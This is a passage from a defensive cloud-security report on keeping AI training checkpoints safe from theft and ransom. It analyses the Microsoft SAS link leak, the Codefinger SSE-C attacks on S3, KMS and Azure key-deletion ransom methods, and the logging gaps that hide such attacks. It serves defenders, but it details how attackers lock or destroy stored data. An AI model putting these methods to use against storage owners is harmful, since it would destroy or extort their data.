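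The type of operation might reveal more than the volume of data transferred. A researcher following the instructions on GitHub would download a named file and have no reason to list the account's contents, while a stranger exploring the account would probably start by listing them. Requests to list containers with a SAS token would therefore be suspicious even if they moved almost no data, as would writes and deletions. However, Microsoft staff might have used SAS tokens for the same operations, and the metrics do not distinguish between tokens.

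The metrics would not help detect a small theft by someone who already knew a file's name. A file of passwords might be a few kilobytes, and a request for it would look like any other download. Azure also keeps metrics for a limited time, so unless someone had exported them, the investigator would probably have had no metrics from the early part of the exposure.

Full logs kept for 90 days would have given much better answers about a short period. They would have gone back to 24 March, 90 days before Wiz's report on 22 June 2023. The investigator could take the token's hash from any request for a published model, find every other request with that hash, and set aside those for files that Microsoft meant to share. The remaining requests would be the unintended access, and the logs would show the file name, the amount of data sent and the IP address for each. Some of these requests should be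 from Wiz, which could confirm its own addresses. If there were no others, Microsoft could say with some confidence that nobody else had used the link to open the private files since late March.

The logs did not cover the first 977 of the 1,067 days before the report, or 92 percent of that period. A thief who found the link in 2021 and copied the backups once would not appear in the logs, and could have used any stolen passwords for two years.

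To cover the whole exposure, Microsoft would have needed read logs from July 2020 onwards, kept until the investigation. It would also have had to search for two hashes, because the token created in October 2021 had a different signature from the first. Even then, the search would have returned a list of files and IP addresses, and Microsoft would have had to ask internet providers who had been using those addresses.

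## Ransomware that re-encrypts stored data with the attacker's key

An intruder with permission to write to cloud storage can make a checkpoint unreadable to its owner, whereas a thief who only copies it leaves the original intact. In late 2024, extortionists began using one of Amazon S3's own encryption options, server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C), to overwrite customers' files with versions encrypted under a key that only the attackers held. They then demanded payment for the key.

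### How SSE-C works

With S3's ordinary encryption, AWS holds the key and decrypts an object for anyone with permission to read it. With SSE-C, the customer sends a 256-bit key with every request to write or read the object. S3 never stores the key, so customers must track which key decrypts which object. AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)* warns that "if you lose the encryption key, you lose the object."

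AWS introduced SSE-C in 2014, presenting it as a way for customers to manage their own keys without running their own encryption software. AWS's key management service soon offered an easier way to control keys, and few customers seem to have used SSE-C since. Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes in *AWS Ends SSE-C Encryption, and a Ransomware Vector* that he never came across anyone using it in practice. One drawback of SSE-C is that every person and program that reads a file needs a copy of its key.

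When a file arrives with a key, S3 encrypts the file with AES-256, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. It then discards the key but keeps a check value, so that it can recognize the right key next time. AWS's *指定使用客户提供的密钥的服务器端加密 (SSE-C)*, the Chinese edition of its guide to SSE-C requests, describes the check value as an HMAC of the key with random data added. HMAC is the same keyed hash that Azure uses to sign SAS tokens. In simplified form, S3 stores:

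```
encrypted file = AES-256(K, file)
check value    = HMAC(r, K)
```

Here K is the customer's key and r is the random data. When someone requests the file, S3 recalculates the check value from the key in the request. If the two values match, S3 decrypts the file; otherwise it refuses the request.

### Why neither the owner nor AWS can decrypt the files

S3 encrypts an object with whatever SSE-C key the request contains, as long as the request has valid credentials with permission to write. It doesn't check whether the key came from the bucket's owner. If an intruder overwrites a checkpoint this way, S3 encrypts it with the intruder's key and then discards the key. The owner still has permission to read the file but doesn't have the key needed to decrypt it.

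AWS can't supply the key either. It has the encrypted file and the check value, but the check value is an HMAC, and nobody can work backwards from that to the key. It can only be used to test guesses, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. A computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one.

Cancelling the stolen credential prevents further damage but doesn't unlock the files, whereas replacing the signing key ends the exposure from a leaked signed link. An owner who pays and receives the key has to use it to read every file, then write each one back with ordinary encryption. S3 rejects wrong keys, so the owner could test the key on one file first. But the owner can't know before paying whether the attacker kept the key.

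### The Codefinger attacks

The first public account came from Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware. Its *AWS S3 Encryption Ransomware Threat Bulletin* (2024) alerted customers on 18 December 2024, after Halcyon had confirmed two victims in two weeks. Halcyon planned to tell the public on 26 December, but its public account, *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025), did not appear until 13 January. The company delayed because publicity could lead other criminals to copy the method before its customers had protected themselves.

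Halcyon named the attacker Codefinger. By its account, Codefinger used stolen or publicly leaked AWS keys, looking for ones with permission to read and write S3 objects. It re-encrypted the victims' files with SSE-C and set a rule for S3 to delete them within seven days. In each affected folder, it left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and a client ID, which let the attacker match each victim to an encryption key. The attacker also warned in the note that negotiations would end if the victim changed the account's permissions or the files.

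That warning discouraged victims from disabling the stolen key and removing the deletion rule, the two steps they most needed to take. If the rule ran, it would delete the encrypted files, and even the right encryption key could not recover them.

Many ransomware groups also steal data and threaten to publish it. According to Halcyon's *Ransomware Operators Continue to Hone Techniques to Encrypt Data on the Cloud* (2025), Codefinger instead relied on the threat of permanent data loss. Both victims were software developers that ran their systems on AWS, and neither was a Halcyon customer at the time. A Halcyon spokesperson told The Record, in *‘Codefinger’ hackers encrypting Amazon cloud storage buckets*, that the company had no further information about who the attackers were or whom they usually targeted. Halcyon does not report the size of the demands or whether either victim paid.

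Halcyon's description of the permissions is also incomplete. In *Emulating AWS S3 SSE-C Ransom for Threat Detection*, DeJesus reproduced the attack in a test account for Elastic, a security software company. He points out that Halcyon gave little detail about how the victims had set up their accounts, and that permission to read and write objects does not include permission to set deletion rules. If Codefinger set such rules, the keys it used must have had broader access than Halcyon listed, probably full control of S3 or of the whole account.

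Halcyon, which has a commercial interest in making the threat sound serious, overstated it by writing that there was no known way to recover the data without paying. There is no known way to decrypt the data without paying, but an owner with an earlier copy can restore that copy instead. *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), a government alert that the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued ten days later, made an exception for victims who had turned on versioning, which keeps earlier copies of overwritten files.

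### What AWS saw

In *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects*, AWS's incident response team confirmed the basic method and reported a rise in its use. Malicious actors with valid customer credentials were running large numbers of SSE-C copy operations that overwrote existing objects. Like Halcyon, AWS said the attackers had not exploited a flaw in its service.

The copy operations suggest that some attackers never downloaded the data. Mogull describes a slower version in which the attacker downloads each file and re-uploads it with SSE-C. When S3 copies an object over itself, the contents stay inside AWS, so the attacker's internet connection doesn't limit the speed. The 27 minutes needed to download a trillion-weight model at 10 gigabits per second is therefore a poor guide to how much time an owner would have to stop an attack. Monitoring for unusual amounts of data leaving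 the bucket wouldn't detect this kind of copying either.

AWS also said that its automatic defences had already stopped "a high percentage of attempts". It did not give the percentage, the number of attempts or the number of customers who lost data, so many attacks could still have succeeded. AWS has good reason not to explain how the defences work, since the details could help attackers. But it also has an interest in reassuring customers, and outsiders cannot check the claim. AWS cautioned that it can't reliably tell malicious use from legitimate use when the credentials are valid, and advised customers not to rely on its defences alone.

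### The campaign reported in April 2025

Three months after Halcyon's post, Cybernews and the security researcher Bob Diachenko described what may have been a separate campaign. They had found a server, open to the internet, with more than 158 million records of AWS secret keys. Hackread's *Mass Ransomware Campaign Hits S3 Buckets Using Stolen AWS Keys* reports that the records contained only 1,229 unique pairs of key and identifier. Some keys led to buckets that someone had encrypted with SSE-C. Each of these buckets held a note demanding 0.3 bitcoin, then worth about $25,000, with a different payment address for each victim. The operation appeared to be automated.

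The number of victims was probably far below 1,229. SC Media's *Massive AWS access key database leveraged in ransomware campaign* reports that owners had already replaced most of the keys, and that the researchers found the encrypted buckets through the ones that still worked. Neither outlet reports how many buckets were encrypted. The researchers did not know who the attackers were, so it is unclear whether Codefinger ran the campaign.

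Some of the affected accounts were still running normally, and the researchers suspected that their owners hadn't noticed. This is plausible because SSE-C encrypts a file's contents but not its name or other metadata. A listing of the bucket looks much the same after the attack, and the owner finds out only when something tries to read one of the files.

The technique does not seem to have become common. Mogull wrote in January 2026 that it was "not a widespread or common attack technique". Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) gives examples of cloud ransomware from 2025, in which only one attacker, Codefinger, used SSE-C. The others deleted data or misused keys in other ways. None of these accounts names an AI developer as a victim.

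### What decides how much an owner loses

The damage depends mainly on whether an earlier copy exists and whether the stolen credential can remove it.

If versioning is on, the bucket keeps the original when the attacker overwrites it with an encrypted copy. Each version can have its own encryption key, so encrypting the new version doesn't affect the old one. The owner can restore the earlier version without the attacker's help.

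Recorded Future, summarizing research by Trend Micro, reports that Codefinger searched for valuable buckets that lacked versioning and similar protections. If a bucket has versioning, an attacker can still remove the earlier versions of its files when the stolen credential has permission to delete them or to set a rule under which S3 deletes them. Mogull thinks attackers probably used deletion rules this way. Halcyon doesn't say whether Codefinger's rules covered earlier versions or only the encrypted files.

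| Versioning | What the stolen credential can do | Separate copy out of its reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Read and write | No | The owner loses every overwritten file immediately |
| On | Read and write | No | The owner can restore the earlier versions |
| On | Read, write, and delete earlier versions | No | The owner loses whatever the attacker deletes |
| On | Read, write, and set deletion rules | No | The owner can restore files only until the rule runs |
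| On or off | Anything within the main account | Yes | The owner loses only what changed since the last copy |

A deletion rule gives the owner more time to respond than direct deletion does. If Codefinger's rule covered earlier versions, a victim with versioning had up to seven days to remove the rule and restore the files. A victim who spent that week negotiating could have lost both the encrypted files and the originals.

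A separate copy is useful only if the stolen credential can't be used to change it. AWS suggests keeping one in another bucket, ideally in a different account, and offers a replication feature that updates it automatically. But replication also works on files encrypted with SSE-C, so it can copy the attacker's version to the backup. Replication requires versioning on the backup bucket, so the good copy survives there as an earlier version until a deletion rule in that bucket removes it. Owners can avoid the problem by blocking SSE-C on the backup bucket. According to AWS's *Blocking or unblocking SSE-C for a general purpose bucket*, SSE-C files then fail to replicate to it, so the good copy remains the newest version.

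### What this means for checkpoints

Versioning is cheap for files that rarely change, but it costs more in a checkpoint bucket, where a training job may write terabytes every hour and delete old saves to make room. With versioning on, a deleted checkpoint remains as an earlier version, and the lab keeps paying to store it until a rule removes it.

For a rough idea of the cost, suppose a lab trains a trillion-weight model and saves a full 14 TB checkpoint every 40 minutes, the interval Lockwood found in one large run. That is 36 checkpoints a day, or 504 TB. The costs in the table are based on a price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month, close to S3's standard list price before volume discounts.

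| What the lab keeps | Data stored | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Every save for 30 days | 15,120 TB | $348,000 |
| Every save for 7 days | 3,528 TB | $81,000 |
| One full save a day for 30 days | 420 TB | $9,700 |
| Weights from one save a day for 30 days | 60 TB | $1,400 |

Keeping every save for a month is expensive, but it costs less than a lost day of training at the upper end of Microsoft's estimate, which is up to millions of dollars. Keeping one full save a day costs about 3 percent as much, and an attack would then set the lab back by at most a day of training. Labs therefore have a good reason to keep a daily copy somewhere else instead of turning on versioning for every save.

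AWS recommends controlling the cost of versioning with rules that delete old versions automatically. A lab that uses such a rule has to keep old versions for longer than it would take to notice an attack. If the rule deletes them after one day, an intruder who re-encrypts the bucket on a Friday night doesn't need permission to delete anything, because the rule will have removed most of the originals by Monday morning.

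How soon the victim notices depends on how often someone reads the files. A training job mostly writes checkpoints and reads them only after a failure. Meta's Llama 3 run had nearly eight interruptions a day, so a team interrupted that often would probably find out within hours that its latest checkpoint no longer opened. The archived weights of a finished model might go unread for months.

An active training run might also be easier to recover than an archive. While the job is running, the GPUs' memory holds the current weights and optimizer state, and the job can save a new checkpoint to a different bucket. A team that discovers the attack in time should therefore let the job save that checkpoint before stopping it. The team would still lose its older checkpoints.

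Copies of a finished model's weights may survive on the servers that run it for users. Those servers would not have the optimizer state, so the lab could not resume the training run exactly. Training data may be harder to replace than the weights or optimizer state, especially if people labelled it by hand or the original sources have gone offline.

### What the logs show

CloudTrail's default logs would show only part of such an attack. They would include setting a deletion rule, which AWS lists as a bucket-level event, but not overwriting a file, which is a data event.

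| Step in the attack | CloudTrail by default | CloudTrail with data events on |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker overwrites a checkpoint using SSE-C | No entry | Entry with the file name and the use of SSE-C |
| The attacker uploads a ransom note | No entry | Entry |
| The attacker sets a deletion rule | Entry | Entry |
| S3 deletes files under the rule | No entry | No entry, though server access logs record it |

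With only the default logs, an owner hit by Codefinger would have seen the new deletion rule but not the encryption that came before it. The log entry would still have shown which credential made the change and from which IP address, so the owner could have disabled that credential. An alert on new deletion rules would also have warned the owner up to seven days before the files were deleted. But an attacker who set no deletion rule would leave no sign of the re-encryption in the default logs.

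The owner could still work out which files the attacker had encrypted and roughly when, but not which credential the attacker used. Old checkpoints whose modification dates all fell on the same night would be suspicious, and AWS's inventory feature can report which objects use SSE-C.

When data event logging is on, SSE-C attacks are much easier to spot than theft, which can look like ordinary reading. Log entries for SSE-C writes include a specific marker, and most organizations should have no such entries. DeJesus suggests an alert when a user applies SSE-C to a bucket for the first time in 14 days, which would avoid repeated alarms at the few companies that use it routinely. The alert could arrive before the attacker had finished encrypting a large bucket.

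The search DeJesus published looks for uploads, but AWS saw attackers use copy operations, which CloudTrail logs under a different name. A team that adopts his search should add copies to it. AWS also sells a threat detection service, GuardDuty, that can look for possible SSE-C ransomware if the customer turns on its S3 protection.

CloudTrail logs do not help decrypt the data because, according to Halcyon, they record only an HMAC of the attacker's key, and the key cannot be recovered from it.

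### How AWS restricted SSE-C

AWS first let customers decide whether to block SSE-C. In January 2025 it published sample policies that reject any file written with SSE-C, either in one bucket or across all of an organization's accounts. Halcyon recommended similar restrictions. These policies would have stopped the encryption in both campaigns without affecting most customers' normal work. But customers had to know about the problem and apply a policy themselves, and companies that had left working keys in public code were perhaps less likely than most to do so.

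On 19 November 2025, AWS's *Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types* (2025) announced a simpler control, a setting that turns off SSE-C for a bucket. AWS said the same day that it would make blocking SSE-C the default. *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) announced the start of the rollout on 6 April 2026, and AWS finished it in 37 regions by the end of the month. S3 now refuses SSE-C writes, including copies and replication, in all new buckets of the standard type. AWS also blocked them in existing buckets in accounts that had no SSE-C files.

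AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* and its guide to the setting describe several exceptions:

- If an account had even one SSE-C file in any bucket, AWS left all of the account's existing buckets unchanged.
- New buckets in the Bahrain and United Arab Emirates regions do not have SSE-C off by default.
- Anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can turn SSE-C back on.
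- The block applies only to new writes. People who have the key can still read existing SSE-C files.

The account-wide exception is the most important. AWS presumably made it to avoid breaking programs that depend on SSE-C, but one forgotten SSE-C test file from years ago is enough to leave every older bucket in an account open to this attack. The exception may also have left out some earlier victims, because a company that still had files in April 2026 that Codefinger had encrypted would have counted as an SSE-C user. AWS would not have protected that company's other existing buckets, so the company has to turn on the block itself. It could still read the encrypted files afterward if it obtained the key.

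An intruder can also get around the new default, but needs more access than before. Permission to read and write files used to be enough to encrypt them with SSE-C. If a bucket blocks SSE-C, the intruder also needs permission to change the bucket's encryption settings. An administrator's key would have that permission, but a key leaked from a checkpoint upload script might well lack it. CloudTrail logs configuration changes by default, including turning SSE-C back on, so an owner who relies on the default logs would have a warning before the encryption starts, which Codefinger's victims did not.

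Customers can still use SSE-C, although Mogull's title says that AWS is ending it. He welcomed the change because hardly anyone needed the feature and better alternatives exist. There appear to be no public reports of a new SSE-C campaign since April 2026. The new default may be the reason, but the technique was already rare, and victims do not always report attacks.

The change also covers only Amazon's own service. Other companies offer storage that accepts the same requests as S3, and some of them support SSE-C. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs for AI work, describes the option for its object storage in *Use server-side encryption with customer keys (SSE-C)*. CoreWeave doesn't store customers' keys either, so it could not recover a checkpoint that an intruder had encrypted this way. The attacks that Halcyon, AWS and Cybernews described were all on Amazon S3, but a lab that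 keeps checkpoints with another provider should check whether that provider supports SSE-C and whether it can be turned off.

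## Other ways of locking or destroying stored data

AWS began blocking SSE-C by default in April 2026, which took away Codefinger's method, but an intruder who can overwrite or delete files has other ways to hold them to ransom. Trend Micro's *Breaking Down S3 Ransomware* (November 2025) describes five methods. One uses SSE-C, three misuse AWS's key management service (KMS), and one involves no encryption.

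For a victim with no earlier version or backup, the main difference between the methods is who can still recover the files.

| Method | Who could still recover the files | Used in a known attack |
|---|---|---|
| KMS key in the attacker's account | AWS and the attacker, until AWS deletes the key | No |
| KMS key that the attacker imported | Only the attacker, once the copy at AWS is gone | No |
| Key held outside AWS | Only the attacker | No |
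| SSE-C | Only the attacker | Yes, by Codefinger |
| Theft followed by deletion | Only the attacker, and only if the attacker really made a copy | Yes, by Bling Libra |

### KMS keys and the seven-day wait

S3 cannot serve a file encrypted with a KMS key once that key is gone. A public demonstration from 2019 showed how an attacker could exploit this by creating a key in their own AWS account, re-encrypting the victim's files with it, and then scheduling the key for deletion. Trend Micro expects attackers to keep the key in their own account because administrators in the victim's account could take control of a key created there.

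AWS keeps a KMS key for at least seven days after a customer asks to delete it, and Trend Micro thinks there is a good chance that AWS support would recover the key during that time. The victim would have to notice the attack before the wait ends, and AWS would have to be willing to act on a key in an account the victim doesn't own.

Deleting the key is also a problem for the attacker. A key that AWS generates never leaves KMS in readable form, so after the deletion the attacker can't decrypt the files either and can't offer to restore them for a ransom. The attacker could instead keep it and withdraw the victim's permission to use it, but AWS would still have a copy of the key.

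Imported keys remove both problems for the attacker. Since 2016, AWS has let customers generate a key on their own machines and import it into KMS. The customer can delete the imported copy without the seven-day wait, or set it to expire, and AWS cannot restore it. Trend Micro expects an attacker to set an expiry time of 24 hours or less. The attacker still has the original key and can offer it for sale.

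*Simulating Ransomware with AWS KMS* (HC, 2025) describes a test of this in a lab account, using snapshots (saved copies) of a database and a disk. After HC deleted the imported key, AWS could no longer copy either snapshot or restore the database. The test did not include S3 objects. It also required permissions to create keys and import key material, and a credential leaked from a checkpoint upload script would probably lack them. Trend Micro describes a version in which the attacker creates the key in their own account, so the stolen credential would not need those permissions.

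With an external key store, KMS passes each request to a key manager that the customer runs outside AWS, and the key never enters AWS. An attacker who ran the key manager could lock the files by switching it off. AWS would have no copy of the key to recover, so a waiting period would not help. However, the attacker has to keep a server reachable by AWS during the encryption, which could give investigators something to trace.

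Trend Micro knows of no real attack that used imported keys or external key stores. In SC Media's *Ransomware gangs integrating AWS features into their toolkits*, Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd called the research a theoretical exercise and couldn't recall seeing such an attack. His description fits the three KMS methods but not SSE-C, because AWS had confirmed real SSE-C attacks ten months earlier. AWS told Trend Micro that its services were working as expected and that customers can disable imported keys, external key stores and SSE-C across an organization.

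### Theft and deletion by Bling Libra

In the fifth method, which needs no encryption feature, the attacker copies the files, deletes the originals and demands payment for returning them or for not publishing them. SentinelOne's *The State of Cloud Ransomware in 2024* describes copying the data out as a standard first step in cloud extortion, followed by either encryption or deletion.

Unit 42's *Bling Libra’s Tactical Evolution* describes one 2024 case in detail. Unit 42 is the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Bling Libra is its name for the group better known as ShinyHunters. The group found an AWS key in a file that the victim had left exposed on the internet. The key gave full access to S3 but little else, and AWS denied the attackers' request to list the account's users.

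The attackers looked through the victim's buckets, then came back almost a month later and deleted some of them. They also ran a script that created new buckets named after their group, apparently to mock the victim. They emailed the victim, giving them 72 hours to make contact and a week to pay.

The victim had not turned on data events or server access logs. Its default logs showed the attackers listing buckets and later deleting them, but not which files they read in between. The ransom email contained proof that they had seen some data, but not enough for Unit 42 to work out what they had taken. In Trend Micro's description of the method, the attacker copies everything before deleting it, but nobody outside the group knows whether that happened in this case.

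An alert on the first visit would have given the victim nearly a month to cancel the key. The default logs had enough information to trigger one, since they recorded an unfamiliar program listing every bucket in the account.

Bling Libra has since focused on other targets. Unit 42 later named it as the main group behind an extortion campaign over customer data from Salesforce, a business software company. The attackers claimed to have stolen more than a billion records.

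### Customer-held keys on Azure and Google Cloud

Azure's customer-provided keys and Google Cloud's customer-supplied keys are close equivalents of SSE-C. As Microsoft and Google Cloud explain, both services discard the key after each request, as S3 does, so neither company could decrypt a file for its owner if an intruder had supplied the key.

The intruder would need permission to read and write files on Azure, or to read, create and delete them on Google Cloud. A training job that saves checkpoints and deletes old ones may well have all of these permissions. On Google Cloud, the intruder could re-encrypt an object by having the service rewrite it in place, much as the attackers did on S3. Microsoft's instructions for changing a customer-provided key on Azure are to download the file and upload it again, which takes longer and produces network traffic.

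These attacks would be harder to recognize than the ones on Amazon, where CloudTrail marks SSE-C writes if data events are on. Datadog Security Labs' *Holding blobs for ransom* (2026) found that Azure logs a write with a customer-provided key the same way as any other write. Rizzo, in *Detecting and Hunting for Cloud Ransomware Part 2*, found the same gap in Google's logs. An owner on either service could see a burst of overwritten files but not that someone had encrypted them. Datadog reported the problem to Microsoft.

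There are no known attacks of this kind on either service. Datadog found no public report of one on Azure. Rizzo's team at the security company Panther worked out the Google Cloud version by adapting techniques known from AWS. Azure still fully supported the feature in June 2026, and Google's buckets also accept customer-supplied keys unless the owner forbids them. Google is evidently aware of the risk, since a code sample in Google Cloud's *Enforce or restrict the encryption types for a bucket* labels that restriction "Ransomware Protection".

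### Whether a leaked link is enough

On Azure, a leaked link can be enough to lock the files if it contains a broadly scoped SAS token. Microsoft's *Inside the attack chain* (2025) warns that someone with such a token can delete files, overwrite them with empty content, or replace them with encrypted copies. The attacker can encrypt the files on their own machine, so the attack doesn't require SAS tokens to work with customer-provided keys, though they probably do, because the signature on an account SAS covers the token's own fields and not a key sent alongside it. The token that exposed Microsoft's AI research data let anyone who found it read and overwrite files throughout the account, so they could have held its contents to ransom.

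Google's signed links are much less useful to an extortionist. Each link allows one operation on one file. According to Google Cloud's *Canonical requests*, the link's signature must also cover any header (an extra line of information in a web request) whose name starts with "x-goog-". Google's customer-supplied keys are sent in these headers, so a stranger can't add one to an ordinary link. Someone with a leaked upload link could still ruin the file it points to, but they couldn't use the link to download the original first, so they would have no copy to sell back.

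Datadog cites a 2023 case, reported by the security company Sophos, in which the BlackCat ransomware gang downloaded a victim's Azure files in bulk, encrypted them on its own machines and uploaded the results over the originals. A stolen account key would have been enough to do this. Trend Micro's list omits this method, but it works on any cloud, and blocking SSE-C does not prevent it because the storage service receives only an ordinary upload.

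| Method | Access needed | Would a leaked signed link be enough? | Used in a known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure: encrypt files elsewhere and upload them | Read and write files | Yes, if it allows both | Yes, by BlackCat |
| Azure: customer-provided key | Read and write files | Probably, if it allows both | No |
| Azure: new key for selected files | Manage storage and keys, and read and write files | No | Yes, by Storm-0501 |
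| Azure: new key for the whole account | Manage storage and keys | No | No |
| Google Cloud: customer-supplied key | Read, create and delete files | No, for an ordinary link | No |

### Storm-0501 and the deleted key

The best-documented Azure case combined theft, deletion and encryption. In August 2025 Microsoft described an attack on a large company by Storm-0501, a criminal group that had previously used conventional ransomware against schools and hospitals. The attackers already controlled part of the company's own network. They found an automated account with the highest level of administrator rights and no second sign-in step, reset its password, and used it to make themselves owners of all the Azure resources they could find.

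The attackers opened the storage accounts to the internet, fetched the account keys and copied the data out. Then they deleted as many storage accounts, disk snapshots and backups as they could. Azure blocked some of the deletions because the company had set resource locks, which prevent deletion, and immutability policies, which stop anyone from changing or deleting stored files. The attackers had administrator rights, so they removed many of these protections and continued. They used an employee's Microsoft Teams account to demand the ransom.

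Where immutability policies still protected the data, the attackers turned to encryption. They created a new key in the victim's own Azure environment, encrypted files with it and deleted the key. The attempt failed because Azure keeps a deleted key recoverable for 90 days by default. Microsoft requires this protection for any vault that holds a storage encryption key, along with a second setting that stops people from erasing the key early.

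Datadog points out that Microsoft's description of the encryption is incomplete. The feature that Storm-0501 used applies a key only to newly written files, so the attackers must have rewritten the existing files or copied them and deleted the originals. An immutability policy should have prevented both the rewriting and the deletion. Perhaps they encrypted unprotected files in the same storage accounts.

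Datadog also describes a faster method that it has not seen in a real attack. Azure encrypts each storage account with its own key and lets the customer protect that key with a second one. An intruder who replaces the customer's key with a new key and then deletes the new key can lock the whole account without reading or rewriting any files. The attack would create no unusual traffic, and a developer that keeps all its checkpoints in one account could lose access to all of them at once.

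The recovery period also applies to this method, but an attacker can shorten it to seven days or, with very high administrator rights, keep the key in a separate Azure organization that the victim can't reach. Datadog thinks a victim would then have no option but to pay. That may be too pessimistic. Microsoft would presumably still hold the deleted key for at least a week and might agree to restore it, as Trend Micro expects AWS to do.

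### Theft or encryption against a model developer

An extortionist who encrypts files in place needs no storage of their own, because the data stays in the victim's bucket at the victim's expense. A thief who wants to sell the files back has to copy them first and pay to store the copies. At 10 gigabits per second, copying one set of weights for a trillion-weight model takes less than half an hour, but copying a week of full checkpoints saved every 40 minutes would take 33 days.

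A thief would therefore probably copy the latest weights and delete everything else, whatever they claimed in the ransom note. Deletion is quick because a single request can remove an entire Azure storage account. Like Bling Libra's victim, a victim without read logs could not tell whether the attacker had the files to give back. The victim could ask for a sample file, but this would show only that the attacker had kept that one.

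The owner may notice data being copied, but can't count on it. Microsoft warns that attackers can move data to their own Azure subscription over Microsoft's internal network, or slow the transfer to stay below alarm thresholds. In a more recent case, Microsoft found that a group it calls Storm-2949 had used account keys and SAS tokens to download large amounts of data from a company's storage accounts over several days. Microsoft does not report that the group encrypted or deleted any of the data.

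For a model developer, theft is probably the greater danger, whether or not the attacker also deletes the data. A developer with a good backup can recover from encryption or deletion within hours or days, so it has little reason to pay for a key. The backup doesn't help if the attacker has the weights and threatens to publish them or sell them to a competitor. Even if the developer paid, it could never confirm that the thief had destroyed every copy.

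## Controls for checkpoint storage and what each would have stopped

To protect its checkpoints from theft and destruction, a lab needs some controls that keep strangers out and others that limit the damage an intruder can do. The steps in the Microsoft exposure and the Codefinger attacks show where each control would have applied.

### The two cases step by step

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real break-ins. Each technique has an identifier, so defenders can compare different attacks in the same terms, and most come with suggested countermeasures.

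The current version of MITRE ATT&CK is v20, released on 13 October 2026. Its *Updates* (2026) lists no retired techniques in the part of the catalogue that covers company and cloud systems.

| Step | Microsoft exposure | Codefinger | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential leaks | A researcher published an account SAS on GitHub | Victims' AWS keys leaked or someone stole them | Closest: Credentials In Files (T1552.001) |
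| Someone finds it | Wiz found it during a scan | The attackers looked for keys that could read and write | Code Repositories (T1593.003), if the credential was in public code |
| Used to read | Wiz saw private files; no other reader is known | Not reported | Cloud Storage Object Discovery (T1619), then Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) |
| Used to write | Possible, but no known case | The attackers overwrote files | Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) |
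| Data locked | Possible, but no known case | The attackers used SSE-C and set a deletion rule | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) and Lifecycle-Triggered Deletion (T1485.001) |
| Evidence absent | Microsoft has not said what it logged | The default logs would have missed the encryption | None |

MITRE ATT&CK's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) fits both cases only loosely. It covers attackers who find passwords and keys in files, whereas the first step in both cases was usually an owner's mistake. Using a stolen AWS key also counts as Cloud Accounts (T1078.004), one of the labels in Elastic's published detection rule *Unusual AWS S3 Object Encryption with SSE-C*. That label suits a SAS token less well, because the person using the token doesn't sign in to any account.

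The encryption step fits the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue best. ATT&CK's *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019) now names SSE-C and cites Halcyon's report. AWS's *Data Encrypted for Impact*, part of its own extension of the catalogue, gives the method a separate identifier, T1486.A001.

The last step has no technique because techniques describe what attackers do, and here the owner never turned the log on. The nearest entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), covers intruders who switch cloud logs off. Its identifier is T1685.002, but guides written before MITRE reorganized this part of the catalogue in April 2026 use T1562.008. A team that checks its defences only against ATT&CK techniques could therefore overlook missing logs, which left Bling Libra's victim unable to tell what the group had taken.

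### What each control would have done

The costs below use the earlier example of a trillion-weight model that saves a 14 TB checkpoint every 40 minutes. The logging cost instead assumes 155 saves a day.

| Control | What it does | Microsoft exposure | Codefinger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account for public files | Keeps private files out of reach of public links | Would have protected the private files | No effect | Staff have to keep private files out of it |
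| No account-key access (Azure) | Makes Azure reject account and service SAS tokens | Would have stopped it | Does not apply to AWS | Some programs and tools stop working |
| SAS expiry policy set to "Block" | Limits how long a token can last | Would have shortened it | Does not apply to AWS | Someone has to keep replacing links |
| Short-lived credentials | Replace permanent keys with ones that expire in hours | Would have stopped it only if account keys were also off | Would probably have stopped it | Programs have to renew them |
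| Network limits | Reject requests from outside approved networks | Would have stopped it, along with the public downloads | Would have stopped it unless the attackers were inside the network | Partners need approved addresses or private connections |
| Object logging with alerts | Records reads and writes and warns of unusual ones | Would have shown who used the link | Could have limited the damage | Up to $271 a day for saves |
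| Versioning | Keeps overwritten and deleted files | Would have allowed repair of altered files, but not prevented theft | Would have allowed recovery, possibly only until the deletion rule ran | $81,000 a month to keep every save for a week |
| Write-once retention | Stops anyone deleting or changing a file for a set time | Would have protected locked files from changes, but not theft | Would have saved any locked files | The owner cannot delete the files early either |
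| Copy in an account the training system cannot alter | Leaves a good copy after an attack | No effect on theft | Would have saved everything up to the last copy | $9,700 a month for one full save a day, kept 30 days |

Blocking SSE-C would also have stopped Codefinger's encryption, at almost no cost to customers who don't use the feature.

Narrowing permissions is another simple protection. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cloud Storage Object Discovery* (2021) recommends letting accounts list stored objects only if they need to. A stranger with a read-only token that could not list files would have had to guess the names of the employees' backups. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Destruction* (2024) recommends limiting who can change a bucket's deletion rules. A program that uploads checkpoints does not need that permission. Without it, Codefinger could still have encrypted the files but could not have used those rules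 to schedule them for deletion in seven days.

### A separate account for public files

Microsoft's researchers shared the link so that the public could download their models, and blocking public access would have defeated that purpose. If they had kept the models in a separate storage account, the same token would have exposed no private data, though a stranger could still have used it to replace the models.

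The team could also have avoided that risk by using no token. Azure lets an owner open a container to anonymous readers, who can download files but not change them. Microsoft has since turned anonymous access off by default for new storage accounts, so a team has to allow it for the account and then for the container. Anonymous reading still works when the owner has forbidden account keys, according to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*. An account set up this way has no link that could leak or would need renewing when it expired.

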